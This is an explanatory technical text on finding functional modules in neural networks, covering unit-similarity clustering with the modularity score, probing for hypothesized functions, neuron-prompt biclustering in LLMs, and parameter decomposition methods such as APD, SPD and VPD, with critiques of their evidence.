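The other downstream measure uses the loss L, the error that training reduces. A Hessian is a table of second derivatives, and each entry here gives how much the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the activation of another:

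$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

In machine learning, "the Hessian" usually means second derivatives with respect to the weights, but these are with respect to activations.

The two curve-detecting units described earlier, one raising the score for "8" and the other lowering the score for "1", show how the measures differ. Their covariance is high, but their output sensitivity is zero because no output responds to both. The Hessian entry is slightly above zero. If the network uses the usual classifier loss and each unit moves its score by 1 per unit of activation, the entry for one image is the probability the network gives to "8" times the probability it gives to "1", so the two units interact mainly on images that could be either digit.

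The normalized version of each measure divides by the units' similarity to themselves:

$$\hat S_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\max\left(\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}},\ \varepsilon\right)}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Normalized covariance is the absolute correlation. Without normalization, a few units with very large activations can dominate the result. But how strongly a unit varies may be meaningful, so Lange and colleagues kept both the normalized and unnormalized versions.

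All four measures look for units that do the same job, so they can miss units that do different jobs in the same computation. In the toy network, hidden unit h1 responds only to a and c, and h2 only to b and d, so their input sensitivity is zero. If the numbers in each pair are independent and come from the same range, the covariance of h1 and h2 is zero too. Raising h1 raises both outputs, while raising h2 raises s and lowers t. The products of these effects are 1 for s and −1 for t, which cancel, so the output sensitivity is also zero. With a squared-error loss on both outputs, the Hessian entry is zero for the same reason. None of the measures would therefore group h1 with h2, although removing either one spoils both the addition and the subtraction.

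### The modularity score Q

Once every pair has a similarity, the analyst needs a way to compare partitions, that is, ways of dividing the units into clusters. Lange and colleagues used the modularity score Q, which network scientists developed to find communities in graphs. First they set each unit's similarity to itself to zero and divide the whole table by its sum, giving a table Ã whose entries add up to 1. With P as a table of zeros and ones that assigns units to clusters, and **1** as a column of ones, the score is

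$$Q = \text{Tr}(P^\top \tilde A P) - \text{Tr}(P^\top \tilde A \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde A P) = \sum_c \left(w_c - d_c^2\right)$$

In the simpler form on the right, w_c is the share of all similarity that lies inside cluster c, and d_c is the share that belongs to the units in c, counting their similarity both to one another and to units outside c. If similarity were distributed at random while each unit kept its total, the expected share inside the cluster would be d_c². Q is the total excess of w_c over d_c² across clusters.

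Suppose a layer has four units. Units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do units 3 and 4, and every other pair has 0.1. Counting each pair in both directions, the table sums to 2 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) = 4.4. The two pairs account for 3.6 of this, or 0.818. Each pair holds half of the total similarity, so chance predicts 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Q is 0.318. Other partitions of the same units do worse:

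| Partition | Similarity inside clusters | Expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.818 | 0.500 | 0.318 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.409 | 0.375 | 0.034 |
| all four together | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| all four separate | 0.000 | 0.250 | −0.250 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 0.091 | 0.500 | −0.409 |

Putting all the units in one cluster always gives a Q of zero, so large clusters don't raise the score by themselves. But the maximum Q depends on the number of clusters. With c clusters of equal weight and no similarity between them, Q is 1 − 1/c, which is 0.5 for two clusters and 0.8 for five. A Q of 0.32 is therefore fairly high for two clusters and modest for five.

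### Searching for the best partition

Ten units can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, and no known method finds the best partition quickly in large layers. Lange and colleagues use an approximate search that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It subtracts the chance expectation from every entry of Ã, then takes the leading eigenvector of the resulting table, a list with one number per unit, and splits the units by sign. In the example, this list is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the two pairs. The search then splits each new cluster the same way, keeping a split only if it raises Q. Within the pair {1, 2}, both signs are the same, so the search stops there.

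The second stage corrects mistakes. The algorithm picks a unit at random and computes Q for every cluster the unit could join, including a new one of its own. It then chooses one of these clusters at random, strongly favoring those with high Q. With two options, the setting used in the paper picks the better one about 97% of the time. The occasional worse move helps the search escape from partitions that no single move can improve. Both stages contributed to the final scores in the paper's tests.

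To count clusters of unequal size, they take e to the power of the entropy of the cluster sizes. Two equal clusters count as 2, while clusters with 90% and 10% of the units count as about 1.4.

### Clusters in digit classifiers

In the preprint of their study, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The networks differed in their regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The team used 14 levels of dropout, which switches off random units during training, nine levels of a penalty on squared weights (L2) and seven of a penalty on absolute weights (L1). They trained nine networks at each level. They discarded the 21 networks that classified fewer than 80% of the test images correctly, all of which had extreme regularization, and kept the other 249.

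They also analysed 500 untrained networks. This comparison is essential because a search for the best of so many partitions can find a positive Q even when the similarities contain no real structure. The untrained networks should have the same architecture as the trained one and be compared at the same layer, since their scores vary with depth.

Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially with the upstream measures. The L2 penalty raised Q somewhat, and the L1 penalty had a weak effect. All four of the researchers' predictions were therefore wrong to some degree. They had expected that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many units, that the L2 penalty would hardly matter, that the L1 penalty would raise Q, and that the similarity measures would broadly agree.

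The number of clusters barely changed with dropout. Q rose because the units within each cluster became almost copies of one another. Lange and colleagues suggest that a copy can supply the next layer with similar information when dropout switches a unit off. In the four-unit example, raising the similarity within each pair from 0.5 to 0.9 raises Q from 0.21 to 0.32, although there are still two pairs with the same division of labour.

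This is one reason why a high Q doesn't prove modular design. Engineers call a system modular when its parts solve different subproblems and can be studied or replaced separately. Redundant copies raise Q without making the network more modular in that sense. The chance baseline is another weak point, because it comes from the study of randomly connected graphs, and Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether it suits similarities between units. The number of clusters is also weak evidence of what the network learned, since untrained networks had about as many, usually between two and six. Lange and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST images, and they also doubt whether recognizing digits has a meaningful modular solution.

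### Where the two kinds of clusters disagree

Lange and colleagues compared the clusters from all eight measures, always within the same layer of the same network, so any difference had to come from the measure. Normalization had little effect on average. The measures mostly agreed within the upstream and downstream families but not between them.

A test added to the published version of June 2022 confirmed the split between the families. An anonymous reviewer had pointed out that if a layer has several almost equally good partitions, two measures could describe the same structure and still lead the search to different ones. The test takes the best partition under measure A, scores it with the similarities from measure B, does the same in reverse and averages the two values of Q. Interchangeable partitions would score well under both measures.

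The published version also adds two architectures, one with 256 units per layer and one with five hidden layers, for a total of more than 300 networks. It uses 100 untrained networks per architecture as the reference. Upstream and downstream clusters still disagreed in both new architectures, but the effect of dropout depended on the architecture. It was much weaker relative to the penalties in the wide networks, where the L1 penalty began to raise the downstream scores as originally predicted. In the deep networks it was even stronger, at least with upstream measures.

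The downstream measures agreed with one another about as much in untrained networks as in trained ones, so their agreement doesn't show that training produced the clusters. Some of this agreement is probably built in, because in a ReLU network one can compute both measures from the same derivatives of the outputs. The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training. Training also brought the upstream and downstream families slightly closer together, and Lange and colleagues think that larger networks and more structured tasks might align them further.

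A downstream measure is the more natural starting point for an analyst who plans to ablate the clusters. Upstream measures suit an analyst who wants to know which differences between inputs a layer preserves. Some researchers cluster recurrent units by how much their activity varies within each task, which is also an upstream criterion.

### Searching for a hypothesized function

Sometimes the analyst has a function in mind but doesn't know where in the network to look. One can then compute the function's outputs on a set of inputs and compare them with the activations at many points in the network. Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, tried this on transformers that perform three additions in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after a division:

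$$c_1 = (a+b) \bmod 59, \quad c_2 = (c_1+b) \bmod 31, \quad c = (c_2+b) \bmod 17$$

For example, a = 40 and b = 30 give c₁ = 11, c₂ = 10 and the answer c = 6. The transformers had three blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP, which gave 93 places to compare.

To create a case with a known answer, they trained one network a block at a time, forcing the first block to produce the intermediate result c₁ and the second to produce c₂. A linear probe, which predicts its target as a weighted sum of activations, recovered each result perfectly at the end of the block trained to produce it. It also recovered them perfectly at 21 other places, many just before or after the correct ones, so even in this case the search only narrowed down the location.

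In a second network, which learned the whole task at once, the linear probe did not find c₁ or c₂ anywhere. Gao and colleagues then tried a probe with a hidden layer, because a network may represent a function of the target rather than the target itself. If a layer holds sin²(x), for instance, a linear probe will not find sin(x). This probe with a hidden layer predicted c₁ perfectly at 16 places and c₂ perfectly at five.

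Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the matched layers capture the intended functions, and note that many layers in the third block gave only 1% accuracy on c₁. But c₁ and c₂ depend only on a and b, so a probe with its own hidden layer could compute them from any layer that still encodes both inputs. Poor accuracy in the third block may mean only that the network has discarded the inputs by then. Both results were also available at the end of the first block, which is suspicious. The same problem arose with the probe that recovered b² from a network that didn't use b², so a match of this kind needs a causal test.

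When there is no hypothesis, Gao and colleagues compare layers with one another, using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This measure can compare layers with different numbers of units, because it uses only the distances between inputs within each layer. If D₁(i, k) is the distance between inputs i and k in one layer and D₂(j, l) the distance between inputs j and l in another, it is

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_1(i,k)-D_2(j,l)\big)^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}$$

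The numbers π_ij match the inputs in one layer to those in the other, and the minimum is over all possible matchings. Suppose one layer places three inputs on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with pairwise distances of 1, 1 and 2. A layer that only rotates this line has a distance of zero from the first. A layer that turns it into a triangle with all sides equal to 1 has a distance of 2/9, because one of the three pairwise distances has changed by 1.

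In the network trained block by block, the layer closest to c₁ was the end of the first block, and the one closest to c₂ was the end of the second. Gao and colleagues also applied the measure to BERT after fine-tuning it to classify restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative. Clustering the distances separated blocks 1–8 from blocks 9–12. This fits their finding that training only blocks 9–12 gave almost the same accuracy as training blocks 8–12 (a 0.04% difference).

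The formula can match an input in one layer to a different input in the other, and the best matchings in BERT did so. Two layers can therefore have a distance of zero even if they place different inputs close together, as long as the overall arrangement is the same. The method compares whole layers, so it can show where processing changes, but it can't separate two functions that run side by side in the same layer.

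### Grouping neurons and prompts together

In large language models, an analyst may know neither the functions nor which inputs would reveal them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, therefore group neurons and prompts at the same time. Statisticians call this biclustering, and it also works on attribution scores. Their procedure for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights is as follows:

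1. Collect prompts. They used 8,400, with 1,200 each for coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They set 1,400 aside for testing.
2. Record the activation of every MLP neuron on every token, ignore its sign, and average over the prompt.
3. Standardize each neuron by subtracting its average over all prompts and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Choose the number of modules, K, and make a rough initial partition. Each module gets a set of neurons and a set of prompts, and each neuron and prompt belongs to exactly one module.
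5. Take the neurons one by one and move each to the module that gives the highest value of the objective.
6. Do the same with the prompts.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until nothing moves.

The objective is the product of two quantities, ξ and B. If module k has neurons U_k and prompts S_k, and A_ij is the standardized activation of neuron i on prompt j, they are

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

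The first is the average activation of neurons on prompts from their own module. Maximizing this alone could produce one huge module and several tiny ones, so B rewards modules of similar size. Dividing 100 neurons and 100 prompts into two equal modules gives blocks of 50 × 50 and a B of 2,500. If one module has 90 neurons and 90 prompts and the other has 10 of each, B is about 198. The uneven partition would need an average activation almost 13 times as high to score higher.

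Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm, IterD, with five standard clustering methods. They scored the modules on the objective and on a separate test, in which a simple classifier had to predict a prompt's category from its average activation in each module. With 20 modules in the 7-billion-weight model, the results were:

| Method | ξ | B (millions) | Objective (millions) | Category accuracy |
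|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.903 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 79.3% |
| Mini-batch K-means | 0.905 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 79.9% |
| Agglomerative | 0.753 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 78.9% |
| Spectral | 0.834 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.3% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.634 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 77.8% |
| IterD | 1.008 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 81.8% |

IterD scored highest on the objective and on category accuracy for every model and every number of modules tested. Its large advantage on the objective is not very informative, because it is the only method in the table designed to maximize that objective, and most of the advantage comes from balance in module size. Its objective is more than 20 times that of K-means, but its average activation is only 12% higher. There is no obvious reason why a network's modules should be equal in size.

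Category accuracy is a fairer test, since none of the methods uses the categories to form its modules. IterD scores about two percentage points higher than the best alternative, and guessing would score 14%. Because all the methods do well, much of the accuracy may come from having 20 averages over different neurons, regardless of how the neurons are grouped. The baselines don't include random groups of the same size, which would show how much.

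### What the module labels establish

Yu and colleagues name each module by collecting the prompts that activate its neurons most strongly and asking a language model what those prompts have in common. The labels include "Algorithmic Programming", "Creative Writing" and "Mathematics & Physics". When they increase the number of modules, K, broad modules are replaced by narrower ones. With 20 modules, for example, programming divides into debugging and software development.

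The labels are evidence that some groups of neurons become more active on certain kinds of text. This upstream fact doesn't show what the neurons contribute to the answer. Some labels describe the prompt rather than any computation. In the five-module grouping, for example, one module responds to short, direct queries and another to languages other than English. Yu and colleagues found that the neurons for information retrieval and direct queries are concentrated in the first layers, and conclude that such functions need only early processing. Prompt length could also explain this pattern, because the first few tokens affect the average more when a prompt is short.

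The modules are "decoupled", as described in the title, because the method assigns each neuron to only one of them. Earlier studies had found that the neurons for different functions overlap considerably, but Yu and colleagues present this rule as a simplification that picks out each neuron's primary function. As further evidence of separation, they show that neurons are much more active on their own module's prompts than on others. But standardization makes each neuron's activations average zero over all the prompts, so a neuron that is above average on its own module's prompts has to be below average on the rest. The choice of prompts also favours separation, because the researchers kept only those that clearly belonged to one category. They would have excluded a mathematics problem in French, which might need two modules at once.

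They report no ablations, so we don't know whether removing the programming neurons would harm programming more than translation. Other studies that group parts by their activations do include ablations. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses independent component analysis, a brain-imaging technique that separates mixed signals into statistically independent sources. Masking some of the resulting networks, which typically contained less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired performance. This shows that the masked neurons matter, but a general loss of performance is not evidence that each network has its own function.

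Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing specific functions. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They grouped the features of the language model Gemma2-2B into 270 "parcels" by how the features responded to different tasks, and linked the parcels to abilities. Suppressing parcels linked to an ability lowered the probability of the correct answer significantly more than suppressing unrelated parcels.

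The comparison with unrelated parcels is the right kind of control, but it has two weaknesses. Sun and colleagues established the links partly from the effects of interventions, so the test is partly circular unless they ran it on different examples. The linked parcels were also already more active, and suppressing an active parcel removes more of the signal than suppressing a less active one. A stricter control would suppress unrelated parcels that are equally active on the same prompts.

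## Splitting the weights into parts that can be removed separately

Parameter decomposition searches for components that add up to the network's weights, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. It can divide the value of a single weight between two computations, which neither masks nor clusters of units can do. Like clustering, it doesn't need a target function.

### A matrix made of two parts

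Suppose a layer turns two inputs into two outputs with this weight matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{A}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

A and B both have rank one, so each is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The row sets what the part reads from the input, and the column sets what it writes to the output. A is the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1), so it reads the sum of the inputs and writes twice that sum to both outputs. B is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, −1), so it reads the first input minus the second, then writes that difference to the first output and its negative to the second.

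Suppose also that the two input values are always either equal or opposite. On (1, 1) the layer outputs (4, 4), all of it from A, because B depends on the difference between the values, which is zero. On (1, −1) the output is (2, −2), all of it from B. So only one part contributes to the output on any given input. Masking single weights would not reveal this, since setting any of the four weights to zero makes the output wrong on both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The top left weight of 3, for example, is the sum of 2 from A and 1 from B.

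The same matrix is also the sum of its two rows, each padded with zeros, but both of those parts matter on both inputs. A and B are the better split only because of the inputs this layer receives. If the inputs were arbitrary pairs of numbers, A and B would usually both matter too, and they would be no better than the rows.

### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train components to meet four requirements:

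1. The components sum to the original weights.
2. As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
3. The rest can be removed on that input, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the first, the components could produce the right outputs with computations the network doesn't perform. Without the second, the split into rows would be as good as A and B. Without the fourth, the whole network could count as a single component.

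Removal in any combination takes more explaining, since it may seem enough that the idle components can all go at once. A layer that simply copies two numbers shows why it isn't. The obvious split has one part for each number, and both parts matter on (1, 1). A false decomposition can do better by having one part for each input it has seen:

| Input | The only part that matters | Output |
|---|---|---|
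| (1, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ | (1, 1) |

A fourth part, the negative of the last one, makes the parts sum to the original weights but isn't needed for any input. Only one part is now needed for each input, and removing all the others at once doesn't change the output. With enough parts, this becomes a lookup table of the training data. But the part for (1, 1) also acts on the input (1, 0). If the analyst keeps it along with the part for (1, 0), the output becomes (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0).

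The example also shows that requiring the parts to add up to the weights guarantees little by itself, because an extra part can always make up the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues point this out with a lookup table of their own. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* had argued that the requirement prevents a decomposition from splitting one linear map into ever more parts.

### Attribution-based decomposition

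*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD splits the network's weights into components, each of which is a full-sized set of weights. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, then runs the network again with only the highest-scoring ones. It trains the components so that this second run reproduces the original output, with a penalty that favours low-rank components.

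APD was tested on small networks with known mechanisms. One compresses five inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Few inputs are active at a time, and each input's column of weights matters only when that input is active, so the correct decomposition has five components, one per column. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, could find at most two. APD found all five, but they were about 10% too small.

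A harder case is a network that computes 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 hidden units, so each unit has to help compute several functions. APD again found a component for each function. Removing half of the components raised the error considerably if that half included those for the active inputs, and barely changed the output otherwise. Some components also computed part of a second function, more often when the 50 units were divided between two layers.

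APD has three practical weaknesses. Every component takes as much memory as the network itself. The analyst has to choose in advance how many components to keep active, and the results depend heavily on that number. Gradients often give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* responds to the memory problem by noting that components can probably be restricted to low rank and few layers, and that training a sparse autoencoder on every layer might take even more computing resources. It also reports that choosing settings was less of a problem in the larger toy networks.

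### Random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three weaknesses. Its method, SPD, learns rank-one subcomponents that each belong to a single weight matrix. A subcomponent needs only one row and one column of numbers, so it takes far less memory than a copy of the network. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

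Small auxiliary networks replace the gradient estimates. For each input x and subcomponent c, they predict a causal importance g between 0 (removable) and 1 (indispensable). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number m:

$$m_c(x) = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

In the matrix above, on the input (1, 1), A should have an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. A then stays at full strength, and B can take any strength from 0 to 1 without changing the output of (4, 4). If the predicted importance of A were only 0.5, a draw of r = 0.2 would give m = 0.6 and an output of (2.4, 2.4). This error raises the importance of A, while a penalty lowers every importance as far as possible without changing the output. These multipliers change with every input, unlike the trained masks described earlier, which stay fixed for a whole target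 function.

SPD matched the known mechanisms more closely than APD did in the networks that reconstruct their inputs:

| Network | Method | Match in direction | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

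A perfect result would be 1 in both columns. SPD also succeeded, and APD failed, on a version of the smaller network with an extra layer that only copies the two hidden values. Of the 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, SPD used the correct number, five for the input weights and two for the copying layer.

In the network with 100 functions, APD and SPD both found 100 parts in the weights leading into the hidden units, but their results differed for the weights leading out. There, APD found about 100 components, one for each function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input and so formed a single large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because it kept an unsuitable number of components active. But they had been unsure of the right answer themselves, and SPD also produced roughly one part per function when they set the penalty on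 importance too high. The importances then fell well below 1 and the outputs became inaccurate, which gives an analyst some warning. Their results for networks with two or three layers also depended on the random starting point.

### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced local loss landscape decomposition, which splits gradients into parts. For each input, the method takes the gradient of a divergence between outputs with respect to the weights. It learns a set of directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to rebuild the gradient for any one input. Christensen and Smith (2025) explain in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that this differs from APD and SPD, whose parts have to add up to the weights.

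The example matrix shows how gradients can distinguish inputs that use A from inputs that use B. Whatever the error at the output, the gradient for the input (1, 1) has two equal columns, while the gradient for (1, −1) has columns that are negatives of each other.

Parts found this way can have a rank above one, so the method could in principle recover a mechanism like the 50-part one above as a single part. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the weights, and removing a part is a large change. Bushnaq and colleagues draw the same contrast with SPD, which tests removals during training.

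### Adapting the method to transformers

The importance functions in SPD process one position at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", they might therefore have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second matters more for predicting what follows "manager". To address this, Christensen and Smith put a small attention layer before the importance functions.

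SPD was tested on a two-layer transformer that had to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token after it. The network has to do this in two steps, and SPD recovered both. Each attention matrix needed only one subcomponent, except the one that carries the identity of the token to be copied. That matrix needed 11, because a single direction could not distinguish all 128 possible tokens.

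Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small, but used only two sentences, one about the sport Kobe Bryant plays and the other about Tiger Woods. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of them in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to name one athlete's sport and hardly affected the other sentence. The model could still name Tiger Woods when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

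The objection that masks can create a function applies again here, because the data is only two sentences. Most of the network's weights are idle on them, and training can use the idle subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the same answers. Christensen and Smith try to prevent this by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the new parts have to work with the original ones.

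### Adversarial removal

A real language model has thousands of idle subcomponents on any input, and random draws will rarely find the most harmful combination. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful combinations. It uses gradient ascent to set the strengths of the supposedly idle subcomponents to damage the output as much as possible, then trains the decomposition to withstand this. VPD also treats whatever the subcomponents leave out of the original weights as one more idle part in each matrix. This closes the spare-part loophole because the correction must now be removable too.

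VPD's other main addition, meant to keep subcomponents simple, is a penalty on those that matter often. A rank-one subcomponent can still have more than one function, because two rank-one parts that write in the same direction add up to another rank-one part. If a subcomponent matters fully on n tokens, its penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). Ignoring the constant factor, a subcomponent that matters on 64 tokens has a penalty of 64 × 6.02 = 385. Splitting it into eight subcomponents that matter on eight tokens each lowers the total to 8 × 8 × 3.17 = 203. The simple penalty on importance would be 64 in both cases. Some subcomponents still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the value they read was strongly positive or strongly negative.

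### A language model with 67 million weights

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer they had trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. They left out the tables that translate between tokens and activations, which contain more than half of the model's weights. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each token.

To judge how well these reproduce the model, they measured the loss (lower is better) with different subcomponents active. They also worked out how much of the original training the model had needed to reach the same loss:

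| Active subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows that the model does a good deal worse with only the important subcomponents, although the losses look similar. It performs as it did after about a tenth of its training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced just one layer of GPT-4.

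The results were worse in the adversarial test, where the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly idle parts does more harm than replacing the whole model with that one.

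Bushnaq and colleagues expect better training to make the decomposition more robust, but they don't want it to be completely robust. Idle parts always interfere slightly with the output, and someone who searches hard enough can find a combination of removals where these tiny effects add up enough to matter. They suggest asking instead whether the decomposition withstands the removals that someone would make in practice. This is reasonable, but it makes "removable in any combination" a matter of degree, and they say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

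Bushnaq and colleagues compared pruning with and without the adversarial search on single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". When they pruned the subcomponents with ordinary masks, six were enough to raise this to 0.895, but under adversarial removal the same six left it below 0.0005. Pruning with the search kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under adversarial removal was 0.443. The six belong to two sensible pathways, one that carries femaleness forward from "princess" and one that detects the verb, but many other parts suppress rival predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the earlier work on subnetworks has the same problem, which would include most of the masks described above.

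The same analysis of "The prince lost his crown" kept 160 subcomponents. Of these, 95 were also kept at the same positions in the first sentence, giving an intersection over union (IoU) of 95/215, or 0.44. The parts that carry femaleness were missing, while the pathway that detects "lost" appeared again. Determining how much of this overlap is specific to the task would require the same analysis of an unrelated sentence.

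### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP block, trained to imitate it with few active units. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD on the final output and the transcoders on each layer's activations. When they matched the training goals, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, although it depended less on being tested the same way it was trained.

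The evidence on splitting is stronger. Transcoders given more units use nearly all of them, dividing broad functions into narrower ones. But VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents when given anywhere from half to four times the usual number.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared how coherent the parts are by giving a language model five texts and having it pick out the one on which a part was not active. When very low importances were ignored, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

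### Attention spread over several heads

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine how much to attend to each. VPD splits both the query matrix and the key matrix into subcomponents, so each comparison becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from each matrix. The same pair can contribute to comparisons in more than one head.

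In the model's second layer, VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. An analyst working with whole heads would probably notice only the head that places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and call it the previous-token head.

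The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. The query subcomponent therefore serves two behaviours, which looks like reuse. However, it matters on 97% of all tokens, so it may be closer to the components that Li and Subramani found necessary for nearly everything.

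A more selective query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mostly when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". Two key subcomponents with overlapping roles detect those three words. Most of this computation takes place in one head, and some in another.

### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent carries out one step, changing what it writes should change that step and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They kept the row that determines what it reads and replaced the column that determines what it writes with one that raises the probability of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

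Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank change to the weights. With 10 examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on the text around emoticons but worse on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better on both. They say they chose a favourable case, since the model happened to have subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and that this was the first editing technique they tried. The result confirms what the subcomponent does, but it is not yet strong evidence for editing models this way.

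### From subcomponents to modules

A rank-one part of one matrix is usually too small to be a functional module. It reads one quantity and writes it somewhere else, whereas adding two numbers or closing a bracket takes many such steps in several layers. VPD therefore has an optional last stage that merges these rank-one subcomponents into full parameter components, using the grouping chosen to give the shortest description of which parts matter on which tokens.

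In a simplified calculation with 10,000 subcomponents in use, naming one takes about 13.3 bits. If two subcomponents matter on the same 100 tokens and nowhere else, naming them separately takes about 2,660 bits, while naming them as a single component takes about 1,330. If each matters on 100 tokens but they share only 10, a merged component would include an unneeded part on the other 180. A setting called α determines how strongly this extra complexity counts against a merger.

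One component found in this way consists of subcomponents that respond to opening angle brackets, including one in the second layer's attention and two in the third's. All of them help the model predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". A search for modules should produce results like this, but there are few others, and VPD has so far provided much more evidence about individual subcomponents than about the modules they form. Bushnaq and colleagues found most subcomponents understandable by themselves and rarely used the clustering. They also didn't tune α carefully. The clustering only groups subcomponents that matter at the same position, and the query and key of a copying mechanism may never do so, which would leave them in separate groups.

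Clustering subcomponents after training also affects the adversarial test. During training, two subcomponents of the same mechanism have to withstand being removed separately, whereas a single component would only have to withstand being removed as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters, and suggest combining the two stages.

### Scale, settings and the assumption of mechanisms

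The four-layer model is tiny by current standards, and Christensen and Smith's work on the larger GPT-2 Small covered only two sentences. One reason for the small scale is the amount of computation needed, since VPD has to train the subcomponents, a transformer that predicts their importance and the adversarial removals together. Bushnaq and colleagues hope for more efficient versions of the transformer and the adversarial removals. They also suggest decomposing a model on only the data of interest, which would take less computation, but the GPT-2 Small results suggest that narrow data makes it easier for idle parts to take on new computations.

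SPD no longer needs the number of active components in advance, but its results still depend on the penalty on importance. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that the penalty needs much less precise tuning than that number did. In an idealized network whose idle mechanisms have no effect, any small positive penalty would work. But the adversarial test shows that idle parts in the language model have effects, so the penalty determines which of them are small enough to ignore. VPD balances five such terms, and Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that they chose the best ones.

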